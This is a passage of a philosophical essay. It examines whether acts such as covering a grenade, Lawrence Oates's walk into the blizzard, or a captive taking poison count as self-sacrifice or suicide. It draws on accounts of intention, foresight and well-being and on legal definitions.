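# Intention, Foresight and Luck in Self-Sacrifice

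## The cases, and three questions about them

Self-sacrifice is giving up one's life, or some other great good of one's own, for the sake of someone or something else. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Some focus on what the person was trying to do and others on what the person knew would happen, while everyday talk of sacrifice often depends on how things turned out. The same disagreement arises in the ethics of harming other people, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

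The usual example is a soldier who covers a live grenade. The philosopher J. O. Urmson made it famous in his 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes", quoted in Archer's *Heroic Supererogation*. A squad is practising with live grenades when one slips from a man's hand and rolls close to the group, and another man "sacrifices his life by throwing himself on the grenade". In a real case from 1965, Private Milton Olive threw himself on an enemy grenade during a patrol northwest of Saigon (HISTORY.com editors, 2009, *173rd Airborne trooper dives onto live grenade, saving comrades*). He died, and four other soldiers survived, including his platoon leader.

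Urmson leaves open some details that matter later. In the version used here, the soldier believes that the grenade is about to go off, that covering it will almost certainly kill him, and that the others will die if nobody covers it. He does not want to die, and would kick the grenade into a ditch instead if he could. The grenade explodes, he dies and the others live.

Six more cases change one or more of these details.

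In Dud, the soldier does exactly the same thing, but the grenade fails to explode and he gets up unhurt. He was as ready to die as the man in the original case, and the squad was never in danger.

In Poison, a captive knows where her comrades are hiding and expects to give them away under torture. She takes poison so that she cannot betray them, and dies.

In Firefighter, a man goes into a burning house to save a child, knowing that he has about a one-in-ten chance of dying. The child gets out, but the man dies.

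In Swimmer, a woman sees a boy in trouble a short way off a beach. The water is calm and she swims well. She gets the boy to where he can stand, and then a current that nobody knew about drags her under.

In Despair, a soldier already wants to die, for reasons that have nothing to do with his squad. When the grenade lands, he covers it with his body in order to die. The others live, but he did not act for them. The case deliberately leaves out the mixed feelings that real people usually have. A man in that state may also love his friends, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Suicide* stresses, many suicidal people are ambivalent about dying.

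The last case is historical. Lawrence Oates was one of the four men who reached the South Pole with Robert Falcon Scott in January 1912. On the way back, frostbite crippled his feet. Scott wrote in his journal, published in *Scott's Last Expedition, Volume I*, that Oates slowed the party every morning, and on 10 March he called him its greatest handicap. About five days later Oates said that he could not go on and proposed that the others leave him in his sleeping-bag. They refused and persuaded him to march a few more miles. He went to sleep that night hoping not to wake, but woke in the morning to a blizzard. He said, "I am just going outside and may be some time," and walked out. The others tried to dissuade him, and Scott wrote that they knew he was walking to his death. All three of them died too, eleven miles short of the next depot.

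People remember Oates as the man who left the tent so that he would not hold his companions back, and this report uses that version of the case. It is very likely true, but Scott's journal does not quote Oates giving a reason. Scott does report that Oates thought of his mother and was proud to think that his regiment would be pleased with how he met his death.

### Aiming, expecting and chance

A person aims at a result when she acts in order to bring it about, either because she wants it for itself or because something else she wants depends on it. Philosophers call this *intending* the result. Poison is the clearest example. The captive does not want death for its own sake, but her death keeps her comrades safe. If she woke up in her cell the next morning, her plan would have failed.

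To expect a result, or *foresee* it, is only to believe that it will follow from what one does. The soldier expects to die, but his comrades are safe because his body stopped the blast, and his death adds nothing to their safety. If he somehow survived, his plan would still have worked perfectly, and he would be very glad. On this reading, his death is a side effect, a result that is neither his goal nor his means of achieving it.

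Swimmer is a case of chance. The woman died because she went into the water, but her death played no part in her thinking, either as a goal or as a consequence she accepted.

The distinction between aiming at a result and expecting it matters most in arguments about war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard pair of cases. A terror bomber sets out to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Many people feel that the terror bomber does something worse, even if the same number die. The soldier's case has the same structure as the tactical bomber's, except that the person who dies is the one who acts.

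Whether someone *wants* to die is a poor guide to whether they intend it. The captive and the soldier would both much rather live. Even the man in Despair would probably take relief without death if anyone could offer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on suicide says that people who choose death nearly always have some further aim. If intending death required wanting it for its own sake, almost nobody would intend it.

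Firefighter and Swimmer are harder to place. The man in Firefighter did not expect to die, since he had a nine in ten chance of surviving. But he knew the danger and accepted it for the child's sake, and he died by bad luck. The woman in Swimmer never had to accept a known danger.

Oates's case is also difficult because, even if he went out for the others' sake, it is unclear whether he needed to die or only to be gone. He first proposed that they leave him in his sleeping-bag, which suggests that he was asking them to march on without him and expected to die as a result. But they had refused to leave him while he was alive, so perhaps only his death would free them to go on, in which case it looks like his means. He had also hoped not to wake, which makes the case harder still because it suggests that by then he may also have wanted to die for his own sake.

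### What it was, whether it was allowed, and what it earns

We can ask three questions about each of these people. Was the act self-sacrifice, suicide, an accident, or more than one of these? Was it permissible, meaning that the person was free to do it? And what credit or blame does the person deserve for it? Answering one question need not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did.

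Part of the trouble is the vocabulary. Windt observes in *What Counts as Suicide?* that in many disputes, opponents of a practice call it suicide while its supporters call it self-sacrifice, martyrdom or heroism. Most people would say that Hitler died by suicide and that Socrates, who drank the hemlock himself, did not. Their opinion of the two men very likely influences that answer. Many philosophers therefore favour describing the act in neutral terms before judging it.

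The dispute over Oates is a good test of how far that helps. According to Suttle's *Suicide*, Tom Beauchamp considers Oates a clear case of sacrificial suicide, while R. F. Holland denies that it was suicide at all, because the blizzard killed him. Neither thinks the worse of Oates. They disagree about how directly a person must bring about his own death for it to count as suicide. Suttle concludes that a morally neutral definition would be of little value, since it would leave out what made people care about the word. He is right that a definition can't settle whether Oates did well, but that seems a good reason to ask the moral questions separately rather than build a moral judgment into the definition.

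Poison raises a similar issue. Some philosophers hold that a captive who takes poison to avoid torture does not die by suicide, because her captors forced her. The obvious reply is that a person forced to sing is still singing. Coercion may well justify or excuse the captive's act, but the act is still suicide.

An act can also be permissible without earning the agent any credit. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, a review of a book by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands but deserves no admiration for it. In his exchange with Dancy, Scanlon traces the difference to two uses of a moral principle. People can use a principle to decide what to do, or use it afterward to assess how someone made a decision.

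The soldier's act seems to be better than merely permissible. Archer reports that Urmson denied it was a duty because nobody could reasonably have demanded it of him and nobody could have blamed him for holding back. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good to do but beyond what duty requires. The risk to the soldier seems to be why he had no duty to act, since he would probably have had to save the squad if he could have done so safely.

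The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) distinguishes supererogation, which is a feature of acts, from praise, which is for people. People can earn praise for doing no more than their duty. Urmson's example is a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-stricken city when most others would run. The man in Firefighter may also have done only his duty, if going in was part of his job. Heroes often describe their own acts this way. John Weidner, who helped Jews escape the Nazis and suffered beatings by the Gestapo, said that he had only done his duty. He may have been wrong about where his duty ended, but hardly anyone would think less of him for that.

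Credit requires that the person really acted. Cooley, in *Suicide*, a review of Michael Cholbi's book of that name, points out that a grenade gives a soldier about five seconds at most. If he fell on it by reflex, like a trained dog, there would be nothing heroic about it. Cooley thinks the soldier can act out of care for the others without having time to deliberate. This seems right, and most people who do brave things quickly would describe them in roughly that way.

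Outwardly, the soldier and the man in Despair act alike. Each falls on a grenade and dies, and the squad lives. Almost everyone would call the soldier's act self-sacrifice, but most people would hesitate to say the same of the other man's. A test that Suttle applies to Oates helps to explain why. Suttle claims that Oates would not have gone out if someone had convinced him that his death would not improve the others' chances. (This is a guess about Oates. Scott had already written that he doubted whether the rest could get through even without Oates.) The soldier passes the test because he would run if the others had already reached cover, whereas the man in Despair would stay where he was.

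The answer about permissibility may well be the same in both cases. The same lives were at stake, and covering the grenade was the only way to save them. Anyone who thinks that the reasons for and against an act settle whether it is permissible, whatever the person's motive, will say that both men acted permissibly. Those who hold that one must never aim at one's own death will say that the man in Despair did something forbidden and the soldier did not, although they made the same movement with the same result.

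The soldier and the man in Despair also differ in how much credit they deserve. The soldier deserves a great deal for saving his comrades. The man in Despair saved them too, but their safety was no part of why he did it, so it is hard to give him credit. That is no reason to blame a man who needed help.

### The puzzle

The soldier and the captive in Poison are much closer to each other than either is to the man in Despair. Both are nearly certain that they will die, would rather live, and act for the sake of their comrades. But the captive's death itself protects her comrades, whereas the soldier protects his by stopping the blast. So the captive, unlike the soldier, seems plainly to intend to die.

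Many philosophers say this about the soldier, especially those who accept the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as an end or a means. It lets them deny that his act is suicide, but it may also commit them to denying that it is self-sacrifice. If giving up one's life requires intending to lose it, the captive gives up her life, while the soldier, the standard example of self-sacrifice, only loses his while doing something else.

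The words "died for" have the same ambiguity, according to an article in Philosophy Now. Its example is the *General Belgrano*, an Argentinian warship that the British sank in the Falklands War, drowning hundreds of men, most of them conscripts. An eminent philosopher supposedly remarked that at least they had the satisfaction of dying for their country. The men certainly lost their lives, but it is doubtful that they gave them. The article firmly places the man on the grenade among those who give their lives. Nearly everyone would agree, but it is hard to say why he belongs there if his death was only a side effect.

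If self-sacrifice requires only that the agent foresee his death, not that he intend it, then the man in Firefighter does not qualify, since he expected to live. If accepting a risk of death is enough, it is unclear how small the risk may be. And if the soldier intends his death because he was almost certain of it, then the tactical bomber likewise intends to kill the civilians, and the distinction between the two bombers is lost. Cholbi seeks a middle position, on which the soldier's death is intentional though he does not intend it, and accepts the consequence that the soldier dies by suicide.

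Poison is also a less safe example than it looks. Critics of the distinction between intending and foreseeing, including Jonathan Glover, worry that with a little ingenuity one can describe almost any result as merely foreseen. The captive could say that she aimed only at her own silence and merely foresaw her death. If the soldier may say that he aimed only to stop the blast, it is not obvious why the captive may not make the same kind of claim, in which case neither of them intended to die.

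## Definitions of self-sacrifice, and the line between it and suicide

In an influential account of self-sacrifice, *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980), the philosopher Mark Overvold set three conditions. The agent anticipates a loss to himself, he acts voluntarily, and at least one alternative open to him at the time would have been better for him. The soldier meets all three, because he expects to die, nobody makes him do it, and he could dive for cover instead. If Overvold is right, the soldier can sacrifice himself whether or not he intends to die.

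The condition about a better alternative also seems to require that the loss be real. In a note on how a hedonist (someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes) might define self-sacrifice, Overvold describes an act that the agent "correctly believes" to be less than the best for himself. Someone who is wrong about this would not qualify. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, says explicitly that an act is self-sacrifice only if some other act available to the agent would have left him better off overall. By that standard the soldier in Dud sacrifices nothing, since he would have been no better off behind cover.

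Overvold admits that his conditions are probably too weak in one respect, since they count trivial losses, while people usually reserve the term "self-sacrifice" for great ones. The conditions also make no reference to anyone else's good. In Heathwood's example, someone may skip the dentist voluntarily, knowing that going would be better for him in the long run. He meets every condition, but he is merely being weak-willed. So it is safest to treat Overvold's conditions as only part of what self-sacrifice requires.

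### The argument that self-sacrifice is impossible

Overvold argued mainly against a theory of self-interest that the philosopher Richard Brandt once held. On this theory, the best option for a person is the one he would most want, all things considered, if he knew the relevant facts. Every desire counts, including the desire that someone else be happy.

This causes a problem in the soldier's case. He acts voluntarily, which Overvold takes to mean that he does what he most wants to do, and he knows what he will lose. But according to the theory, whatever a well-informed person most wants to do is best for him. Covering the grenade is therefore the best option open to the soldier, and he sacrifices nothing. The same reasoning applies to every voluntary, informed act, so the theory implies that nobody could ever sacrifice himself.

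Overvold uses "want" to include anything that moves a person to act, including a sense of duty. In this sense, the soldier who covers the grenade out of duty still wants to cover it. Overvold thinks Brandt used the word in the same broad way.

Overvold's own example is a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. He is not rich, but he has a large life insurance policy, and he kills himself so that they will have the money. They finish college and lead happy lives. The example leaves out how losing their father would affect them. Heathwood adds that if the father had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time but got over it and had a long and satisfying life. It seems obvious that the father gave up something very valuable, but the theory Overvold attacks implies that he did what was best for himself.

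Overvold avoids this problem by counting towards a person's self-interest only his desires for things that could not happen at a given time unless he existed at that time. The father's desire to eat a good meal counts because he must exist to eat it, but his desire that his sons graduate does not, because they can graduate after he is dead. The soldier's desire that his squad survive is excluded for the same reason. His remaining desires, such as to go home and see his family, all favor taking cover. He can therefore act against his own interest even when he wants most of all to save the others.

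The repair excludes too much. Heathwood points out that if what someone wants most tonight is for his team to win, and it wins, then something has surely gone well for him, even though the team could have won without him. The same is true if he wants his children to succeed and they do. Brandt accepted Overvold's original objection, but he too found the repair counterintuitive. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), he rejected the whole idea that well-being consists in getting what one wants, partly because people don't think an event worthwhile unless they like it when it happens.

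Heathwood keeps the idea and counts every desire, but changes how to compare two lives. He asks which life would contain the greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, rather than which life the father prefers at the moment of choice. The long life contains some lasting frustration about college, but also decades of other satisfied desires, many of which the father has not yet formed. So the long life is better for him even though he prefers the short one. Similarly, the soldier may want most to save his friends when the grenade lands, but if he had lived, he would have wanted and got many other things.

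This is a good answer to Overvold's argument. But Heathwood also holds that people make no literal sacrifice if they would have been even worse off otherwise, such as someone who gives to charity and would have been wracked with guilt if he had not. He says such people may still deserve praise, but they have given up nothing that they did not get back. Heathwood would then have to say that a soldier sacrifices little or nothing if guilt over taking cover would have ruined the rest of his life, which means that caring more about his friends would reduce how much he could sacrifice for them.

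That is hard to believe, and other cases also count against it. Hardly anyone would conclude that the captive in Poison gave up nothing, even if she would otherwise have faced torture and then execution and so may have had little left to lose. The same is true of Oates, who was crippled by frostbite. Since his companions all died too, staying in the tent would probably have gained him only a few more painful days.

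Connie Rosati's account of self-sacrifice avoids this result. Carbonell (2014) writes in *Sacrifices of Self* that Rosati does not require the agent to end up worse off overall. He need only sacrifice interests so closely tied to who he is that he sacrifices part of himself with them. Her main examples are "life, limbs, and loves". The guilt-prone soldier gives up his life, whatever the rest of it would have been like. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by self-sacrifice.

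### Definitions of suicide

The father in Overvold's example dies by suicide on any ordinary definition, and both Overvold and Heathwood treat his death as a clear case of self-sacrifice. A death can therefore be both, so proving that the soldier's death was suicide would not prove that it wasn't self-sacrifice. A definition of one also can't serve as a definition of the other.

The simplest definition of suicide that anyone has seriously defended is any self-caused death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on suicide gives counterexamples. Smokers and skydivers sometimes cause their own deaths, and so does someone who drinks poison thinking it is lemonade. A patient who asks someone else to end her life does not directly cause her death, but many people would call it suicide.

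In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim defined suicide as an act that a person knows will cause his own death. This definition gives the right result in the lemonade case. If near-certainty counts as knowledge, it also makes the deaths of the soldier, the captive and Oates suicides. It does not make the man in Firefighter a suicide, since he thought he would probably live. The usual objection is that Durkheim leaves out the sense in which a suicidal person is *trying* to die. His definition also excludes failed attempts, because a person can't know that an act will kill him if it doesn't.

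Most philosophers who write about the question have therefore turned to intention. The Stanford entry gives a rough version with two conditions. A person's behavior is suicidal if and only if

(a) she believed that the behavior, or something it caused, would hasten her death, and

(b) she intended to die by engaging in it.

The belief in (a) need not be true or even reasonable, and she need not be certain of it, since people very rarely are. But believing that an act slightly raises her risk of death is not enough, since driving is more dangerous than sitting in the living room and nobody thinks drivers are suicidal. The definition leaves vague how likely death must seem, which is probably unavoidable.

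On this definition, the captive in Poison and the man in Despair both die by suicide. The man in Despair would have been acting suicidally even if his grenade had been a dud, because neither condition requires that anyone die. The firefighter and the swimmer fail both conditions. The soldier satisfies (a), and whether he satisfies (b) depends on whether he intends his death, which is the subject of the next section.

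Some philosophers, including Tom Beauchamp and Michael Cholbi, add a third condition, that nobody coerced the person. This would exclude the captive. On this view, someone who acts under coercion carries out another person's will rather than her own.

The Stanford entry bases its objection on two cases. A patient ends her life because an illness causes her severe and continuing pain. Another person ends hers because a torturer causes her the same pain. Both have the same reason to die, and in both cases that reason comes from outside them. It is hard to see why only the first death should count as suicide, merely because a human being causes the pain in the second case.

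Applying the condition to Poison is also odd. In ordinary coercion, the victim does what the coercer wants, like a bank clerk who hands over the money. The captors in Poison want the captive to talk. They give her terrible options, but she chooses to die, which is the one thing sure to defeat them, so it seems wrong to say that they coerced her into it.

Cholbi has also suggested that there may be a third category of death besides suicide and accident. The Stanford entry introduces this category for deaths in which the person's intention is hard to determine. Even someone who wants to die has to overcome an ordinary fear of death, so others may be unable to tell afterward whether the person meant to die. Many psychologists who study suicide go further and treat it as a matter of degree, depending on what the person believed and how strong the intention was.

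This would be a sensible way to classify Oates, since Scott's account leaves his motives unclear. It is less useful for the soldier, whose state of mind is stipulated in the case. A new category for obscure motives doesn't help decide whether that state of mind should be called "intending to die".

### Four accounts of self-sacrifice

We can compare what four simple accounts of self-sacrifice imply about the seven cases. On the *aim account*, a person sacrifices himself if he intends his own death. On the *foresight account*, he need only expect it. On the *acceptance account*, he acts for the sake of someone or something else and accepts the loss as a consequence. On the *outcome account*, he sacrifices himself if he suffers the loss because of what he did and others benefit, whatever his state of mind.

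| Case | Aim | Foresight | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dud | As for the soldier, if the loss need not happen | Yes, if the loss need not happen | Yes, if the loss need not happen | No |
| Poison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she would have talked |
| Firefighter | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swimmer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Despair | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
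| Oates | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |

The aim account gives the strangest results. The man in Despair is one of its two clear examples of self-sacrifice, while the soldier may not count at all, which is almost the reverse of what most people would say. This is because a wish to die is enough for the aim account, whatever the person wants his death for. Requiring that he intend to die *for the sake of others* would exclude the man in Despair and keep the captive, but it would still not clearly include the soldier, who acts for others but perhaps doesn't intend to die.

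The foresight account does better with the soldier but still includes the man in Despair, who also expected to die. The same amendment would exclude him. Firefighter is the more serious problem, because people who die in rescues often expected to survive, and it would be odd to say that none of them sacrificed themselves. Suppose two firefighters go into the same house to save the same child, and both die. One correctly judged that he had about a one in ten chance of being killed. The other, a pessimist, was sure he would be. On the foresight account, only the pessimist sacrificed himself. He may well have been braver, but it is hard to believe that the two deaths were completely different in kind.

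The outcome account is the only one that includes the swimmer and the only one that clearly excludes Oates. The swimmer expected an easy swim, though newspapers do say that people like her gave their lives, and it is a decent thing to say. Oates's companions died anyway, so on this account he did not sacrifice himself, though he would have done if they had reached the depot. The verdict on the captive also depends on facts she could not know. If her captors had already found the hiding place, her death protected nobody and was not self-sacrifice on this account. The man in Despair counts too, because his squad survived, whatever he had in mind.

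The price account agrees best with ordinary judgment. The soldier, the captive and the firefighter count as self-sacrifice, and so does Oates if he went out for the reason people think he did. The man in Despair does not count because he did not act for the others, and the swimmer does not because she never accepted any serious loss. Dud is a difficult case for every account except the outcome account, because it is unclear whether a person can sacrifice something he turns out to keep.

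One problem for the price account concerns small risks. A woman who drives her neighbor to the hospital knowingly accepts a small risk of dying on the road. If she dies in a crash, few people would call it self-sacrifice. Overvold's remark about trivial losses seems to apply to risks as well, so the risk she accepts must be substantial. There is no obvious place to draw the line between a one-in-ten chance of death, which is clearly substantial, and the ordinary risk of a drive across town, which clearly isn't, though many useful words are vague in the same way.

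A harder case is a soldier who is in despair and would welcome death, but covers the grenade purely to save his friends. He would have run if they had been safe, but he does not see his death as a loss. He may still have sacrificed himself, because his life was worth more than he could see at the time, as is often true of people in despair. On Heathwood's measure, the value of what he gave up depends on the life he would have had if he had lived, including the wants he would have formed after his despair had passed. He may therefore have given up a great deal without feeling that he had. But he did not *accept* the loss as the ordinary soldier did, so it seems fair to call his case borderline.

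### Two official definitions

Some institutions have to decide such cases in practice. In the Vatican's *Maiorem hac dilectionem* (2017), Pope Francis created a new route to sainthood for Christians who offer their lives for others. It is separate from martyrdom, where someone else kills a person for the faith, and from the route for people who lived with heroic virtue. The candidate must have offered his life freely and voluntarily, with "heroic acceptance *propter caritatem* [out of love] of a certain and untimely death". There must also be "a nexus between the offer of life and premature death", so someone who offers his life and then dies of something unrelated does not qualify. The remaining criteria, which have more to do with sainthood than with sacrifice, are ordinary Christian virtue, a reputation for holiness and a miracle after death.

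This is close to the price account. The candidate must accept death out of love, but the letter does not require him to intend to die. A believer who did what the soldier did could therefore qualify even if his death was only a side effect, while the man in Despair could not. The criteria are strict in requiring that death be "certain", which, taken literally, excludes the firefighter and probably also a doctor who stays in a plague-stricken city and has a fair chance of surviving. But they do not require that the offer of life save anyone, so the deaths of Scott and the others would not count against Oates.

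The captive in Poison is a more doubtful case. She freely accepts a certain death out of love for her comrades, and nothing in Francis's wording plainly excludes her. But the Church has long taught that suicide is wrong, so it is hard to imagine he meant to include someone who takes poison. "Acceptance" is also a better word for a death that comes to a person than for one she brings on herself.

American law addresses the question by listing deaths that do not qualify for a benefit. The federal government pays the families of police officers, firefighters and other public safety officers who die from an injury in the line of duty. The U.S. Code's *Public Safety Officers' Death Benefits* sets the amount at $250,000, adjusted for inflation. The Code's *Limitations on benefits* denies payment if the cause was the officer's "intention to bring about his death, disability, or injury". The law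 applies only to people serving in a civilian capacity, so it would cover a police officer who did what the soldier did, but not the soldier.

The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Safety Officers' Death, Disability, and Educational Assistance Benefit Claims* (2006) suggest that this rule is not only about what the officer was aiming at. Under them, an officer's intention brings about his death if his intentional action is a substantial factor in it and the death is a "reasonably foreseeable result" of that action. This is broader even than Durkheim's definition, because the officer need not have foreseen his death. By that test alone, a police officer who covered a grenade with his body would have intended his death, and his family would lose the benefit.

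The officer's family gets the money because the regulation's definition of "intentional action" excludes anything done in the line of duty. Nobody needs to decide whether he was aiming at his death or only at stopping the blast. Officials must also presume that the bar does not apply unless there is clear and convincing evidence that it does. This is a practical way to avoid a philosophical problem, and it probably spares some grieving families an argument about what a dead person was thinking. But it also means that officials might not distinguish an officer who covered a grenade *in order to die* from one who did it to save his colleagues.

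Congress has since gone further and lifted the bar on intended deaths in two kinds of cases. The *Public Safety Officer Support Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2022) notes that the Justice Department approved 481 claims under the program in 2017, none of them for the more than 240 officers who died by suicide that year. Under the act, officials presume that an officer died in the line of duty even if he took an action "intended to bring about the officer's death", provided that traumatic events on duty were a substantial factor in that action. They also presume this if he acted within 45 days of such an event and his action was not inconsistent with a psychiatric disorder.

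Lawmakers treated these deaths as the result of an injury the officers suffered at work. They did not describe them as self-sacrifice, and the change does not make them so. The families of two officers may now receive the same benefit although one officer gave his life for others and the other died of harm the job had done to him. That seems right for a benefit meant to look after families, but eligibility for it would be a poor guide to who should get a medal.

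### What kinds of loss count

Self-sacrifice need not involve death, though all the cases so far do. The philosopher Paul Weiss once reserved the word for acts in which the agent dies or would probably die, but Carbonell found no other scholar who agreed. People sacrifice careers, health and years of their lives for others, and Overvold's conditions do not exclude these sacrifices.

Carbonell argues that some losses are overlooked because philosophers have concentrated on money and possessions. They often ask, for example, whether one must ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child. Carbonell is interested in people who lose part of their *identity*, meaning their personality and sense of who they are. William Queen, a US federal agent, went undercover in the Mongols, a California motorcycle gang, in the late 1990s. He expected danger and long hours, but not how much the work would change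 him. His long hair and beard made him look like a criminal even when he was off duty, and he could no longer take his children to a film. He still thought of himself as a conscientious father and a federal agent, but he could not appear as either in public. In a study that Carbonell cites, 48 federal police officers took a three-week course in undercover work, and observers saw about two-thirds of them slip into their false personas outside it.

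Other people lose some of their *moral agency*, the capacities for making moral choices and feeling emotions such as guilt and compassion. Carbonell describes a young man who was the only doctor at a small hospital in rural Liberia. The first deaths among his patients badly distressed him. Later, when a mother took home a sick baby he had been unable to diagnose, he said that it did not bother him. A certain hardness may have been the only way to keep working, and it might even have made him more useful, but Carbonell argues that he still lost the disposition to care that he had arrived with.

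Carbonell thinks it is a mistake to treat these as losses of well-being like any other. One can list the things that make a life go well, such as health, friendship and knowledge, and ask how much of each a person has gained or lost, but the person herself is not one of those things. Comparing how well off she was before and after assumes that she stayed more or less the same. Queen did not, so it is unclear whether to judge his life by what was good for him before the assignment or by what is good for the man he became.

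Carbonell admits that this may be too fine a distinction, since one could add a stable sense of identity to the list. The argument also seems limited in scope. Death removes the person altogether, yet Heathwood readily says that the father in Overvold's example would have been better off alive. The problem arises only when someone survives with different needs and values, which leaves two standards to judge by and no neutral way to choose between them. Even then, many of Queen's losses, such as the loss of time with his children, were bad for him by either standard.

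Carbonell also argues, independently, that even if damage to identity were a loss of well-being, it would be very hard to weigh against the good it made possible. One could assign a loss of ten units to Queen's confusion about himself and a gain of fifteen to his prevention of crimes, but doing so would not show that the gain *made up* for the loss. This seems right, and it applies to more ordinary sacrifices too. Someone who takes a demotion to care for a sick relative may be happier in the end, but she has still given something up. For this reason Carbonell, like Rosati, does not require a net loss.

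Carbonell also counts losses that the person never saw coming, as much of Queen's was. Overvold would not, because he requires the agent to anticipate the loss. They are partly talking about different things, since Carbonell wants to know how much morality can demand of people, so every loss matters, whether or not anyone expected it. Carbonell calls these losses sacrifices and avoids the term "self-sacrifice" for them. In that sense the swimmer's death was a sacrifice, because it was part of what she lost by saving the boy. But she didn't give up her life for him in the way that the soldier gave up his, because she didn't know her life was at risk.

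## What it is to intend one's own death

Most philosophers prefer a definition of suicide on which the soldier's death is suicide only if he intended to die. He knew he would die, but whether he also intended to depends on what an intention is, and philosophers have given very different answers to that question.

Ordinary English makes the question harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three uses of the word. A person can intend to do something later, can do one thing with the intention of achieving another, and can do something intentionally. It is doubtful that people intend everything they do intentionally, and the soldier may be a counterexample.

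### Asking "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe identified what a person intends by asking why he is doing what he is doing. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that the question does not apply if he is unaware of doing it, or knows it only because he has noticed it happening. When the question applies, his answers form a chain in which he takes each step for the sake of the next.

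Whether an act is intentional depends on how one describes it. Oedipus intentionally struck a man, and the same blow struck his father, but he did not intentionally strike his father. So knowing that the soldier covered the grenade intentionally does not settle whether he intended his own death. That depends on whether his death was an end he sought or a means he chose.

The man who throws himself on the grenade does so to stop the blast from killing the others. His death is not part of his reason, and if someone asked why he was getting himself killed, he would say that it couldn't be helped. The captive in Poison would answer differently. She takes the poison in order to die, and she wants to die so that nobody can make her talk.

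Anscombe adds a condition that can test whether someone intends his own death. He cannot do one thing in order that another should happen while accepting that the other won't happen. If someone tells the soldier that he will survive covering the grenade, he still covers it, with great relief. If someone tells the captive that the poison won't kill her, she no longer has a reason to take it.

Oates presumably went outside so that the others could go on without him. Suppose he had learned that a search party would find him alive within the hour. He would still have gone if he only needed to be gone, but the news would have ruined his plan if he thought his companions would never march on while he was alive. Anscombe's method shows what we would need to ask Oates, but Scott's journal doesn't contain the answers.

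People can also give false answers, to themselves as well as to others. In Anscombe's example, a man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house, and he keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He may say that he is only doing his job. Anscombe thought it "obvious bosh" that he could settle what he intended by telling himself this. What he would do if circumstances changed is better evidence, and the next account relies on it.

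### Plans

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) treats intentions as parts of plans, which people use to coordinate what they do over time. This makes intentions different from desires. Someone can rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both.

On this account, an intention has three roles. First, it gives the person a problem to solve, because plans usually start out sketchy and he has to fill them in with workable means, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains. Second, it rules out other plans he could not carry out along with it. Third, it guides his efforts, so that he checks his progress and adjusts.

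Bratman has his own version of the two bombers, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school, and he has worried a great deal about the children. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) applies the three roles to them. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children. If he is considering a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, he has to drop the idea. If the children move, he has to change his target. Strategic Bomber has none of these problems and would be glad to find the school empty.

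The same reasoning applies to the soldier as to Strategic Bomber. Once the soldier has decided to stop the blast, he has to work out how to reach the grenade in time and keep his body between it and the others. If he also intended to die, he would have to work out how to make sure the blast killed him, and he gives that no thought.

He would act differently if he intended to die. If a heavy pack within reach would protect him a little without exposing anyone else, he would use it, whereas a man who intended to die would have to leave it alone. If the grenade rolls away, he goes after it. If it explodes and leaves him alive, he shouts for a medic. He does not look for another way to die or think that he has failed.

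In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff tests whether someone intended a result by asking whether their plan would have gone worse without it. A man named Barrett blew up a prison wall to free some Irish republican friends, and the explosion killed twelve people living nearby. A court convicted him of murder. But his plan would have gone just as well if nobody had died, so by Duff's test he did not intend the deaths, even if he was sure they would happen.

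Unlike the soldier, the captive intends to die. Her plan requires her to work out how to die and to refuse any antidote. If she wakes in her cell with her captors waiting, the plan has gone wrong, and she may well have to try again. But she intends to die only as long as her comrades need her silence, so if they have escaped in the meantime, she no longer has any reason to die and will presumably be delighted to be alive.

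Oates could wake in the snow to find that the others have marched on. If he meant only to free them, he has succeeded and has no need to die, but if he also meant to end his own suffering, he has not succeeded. Despair is a simpler case, because the man fails if he survives.

The second of Bratman's roles needs some care, because Bratman requires a person's intentions to fit his beliefs as well as each other. The soldier believes he is about to die, so he can't sensibly go on intending to be at his sister's wedding in June. Expecting to die rules out such plans just as intending to die does, but it gives him no reason to turn down a chance of surviving.

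Bratman also argues that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending to do it. A man plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible, and if he hits the first through skill, he hits it intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, because he was trying just as hard for that one. He would then have intended two things that he knew he could not do together, which is irrational, and he was not being irrational.

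So even if the soldier brings about his death intentionally, it does not follow that he intends to die.

### Counting everything foreseen

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick set these distinctions aside. In *The Methods of Ethics* he proposed that, for exact moral or legal discussion, "intention" should cover every consequence that the agent foresees as certain or probable. He reasoned that people who foresee bad results cannot escape responsibility for them by pleading that they did not want them. By this definition, the soldier, the captive and Oates all intended to die. The man in Firefighter did not, because a one-in-ten chance of death is not a probable one.

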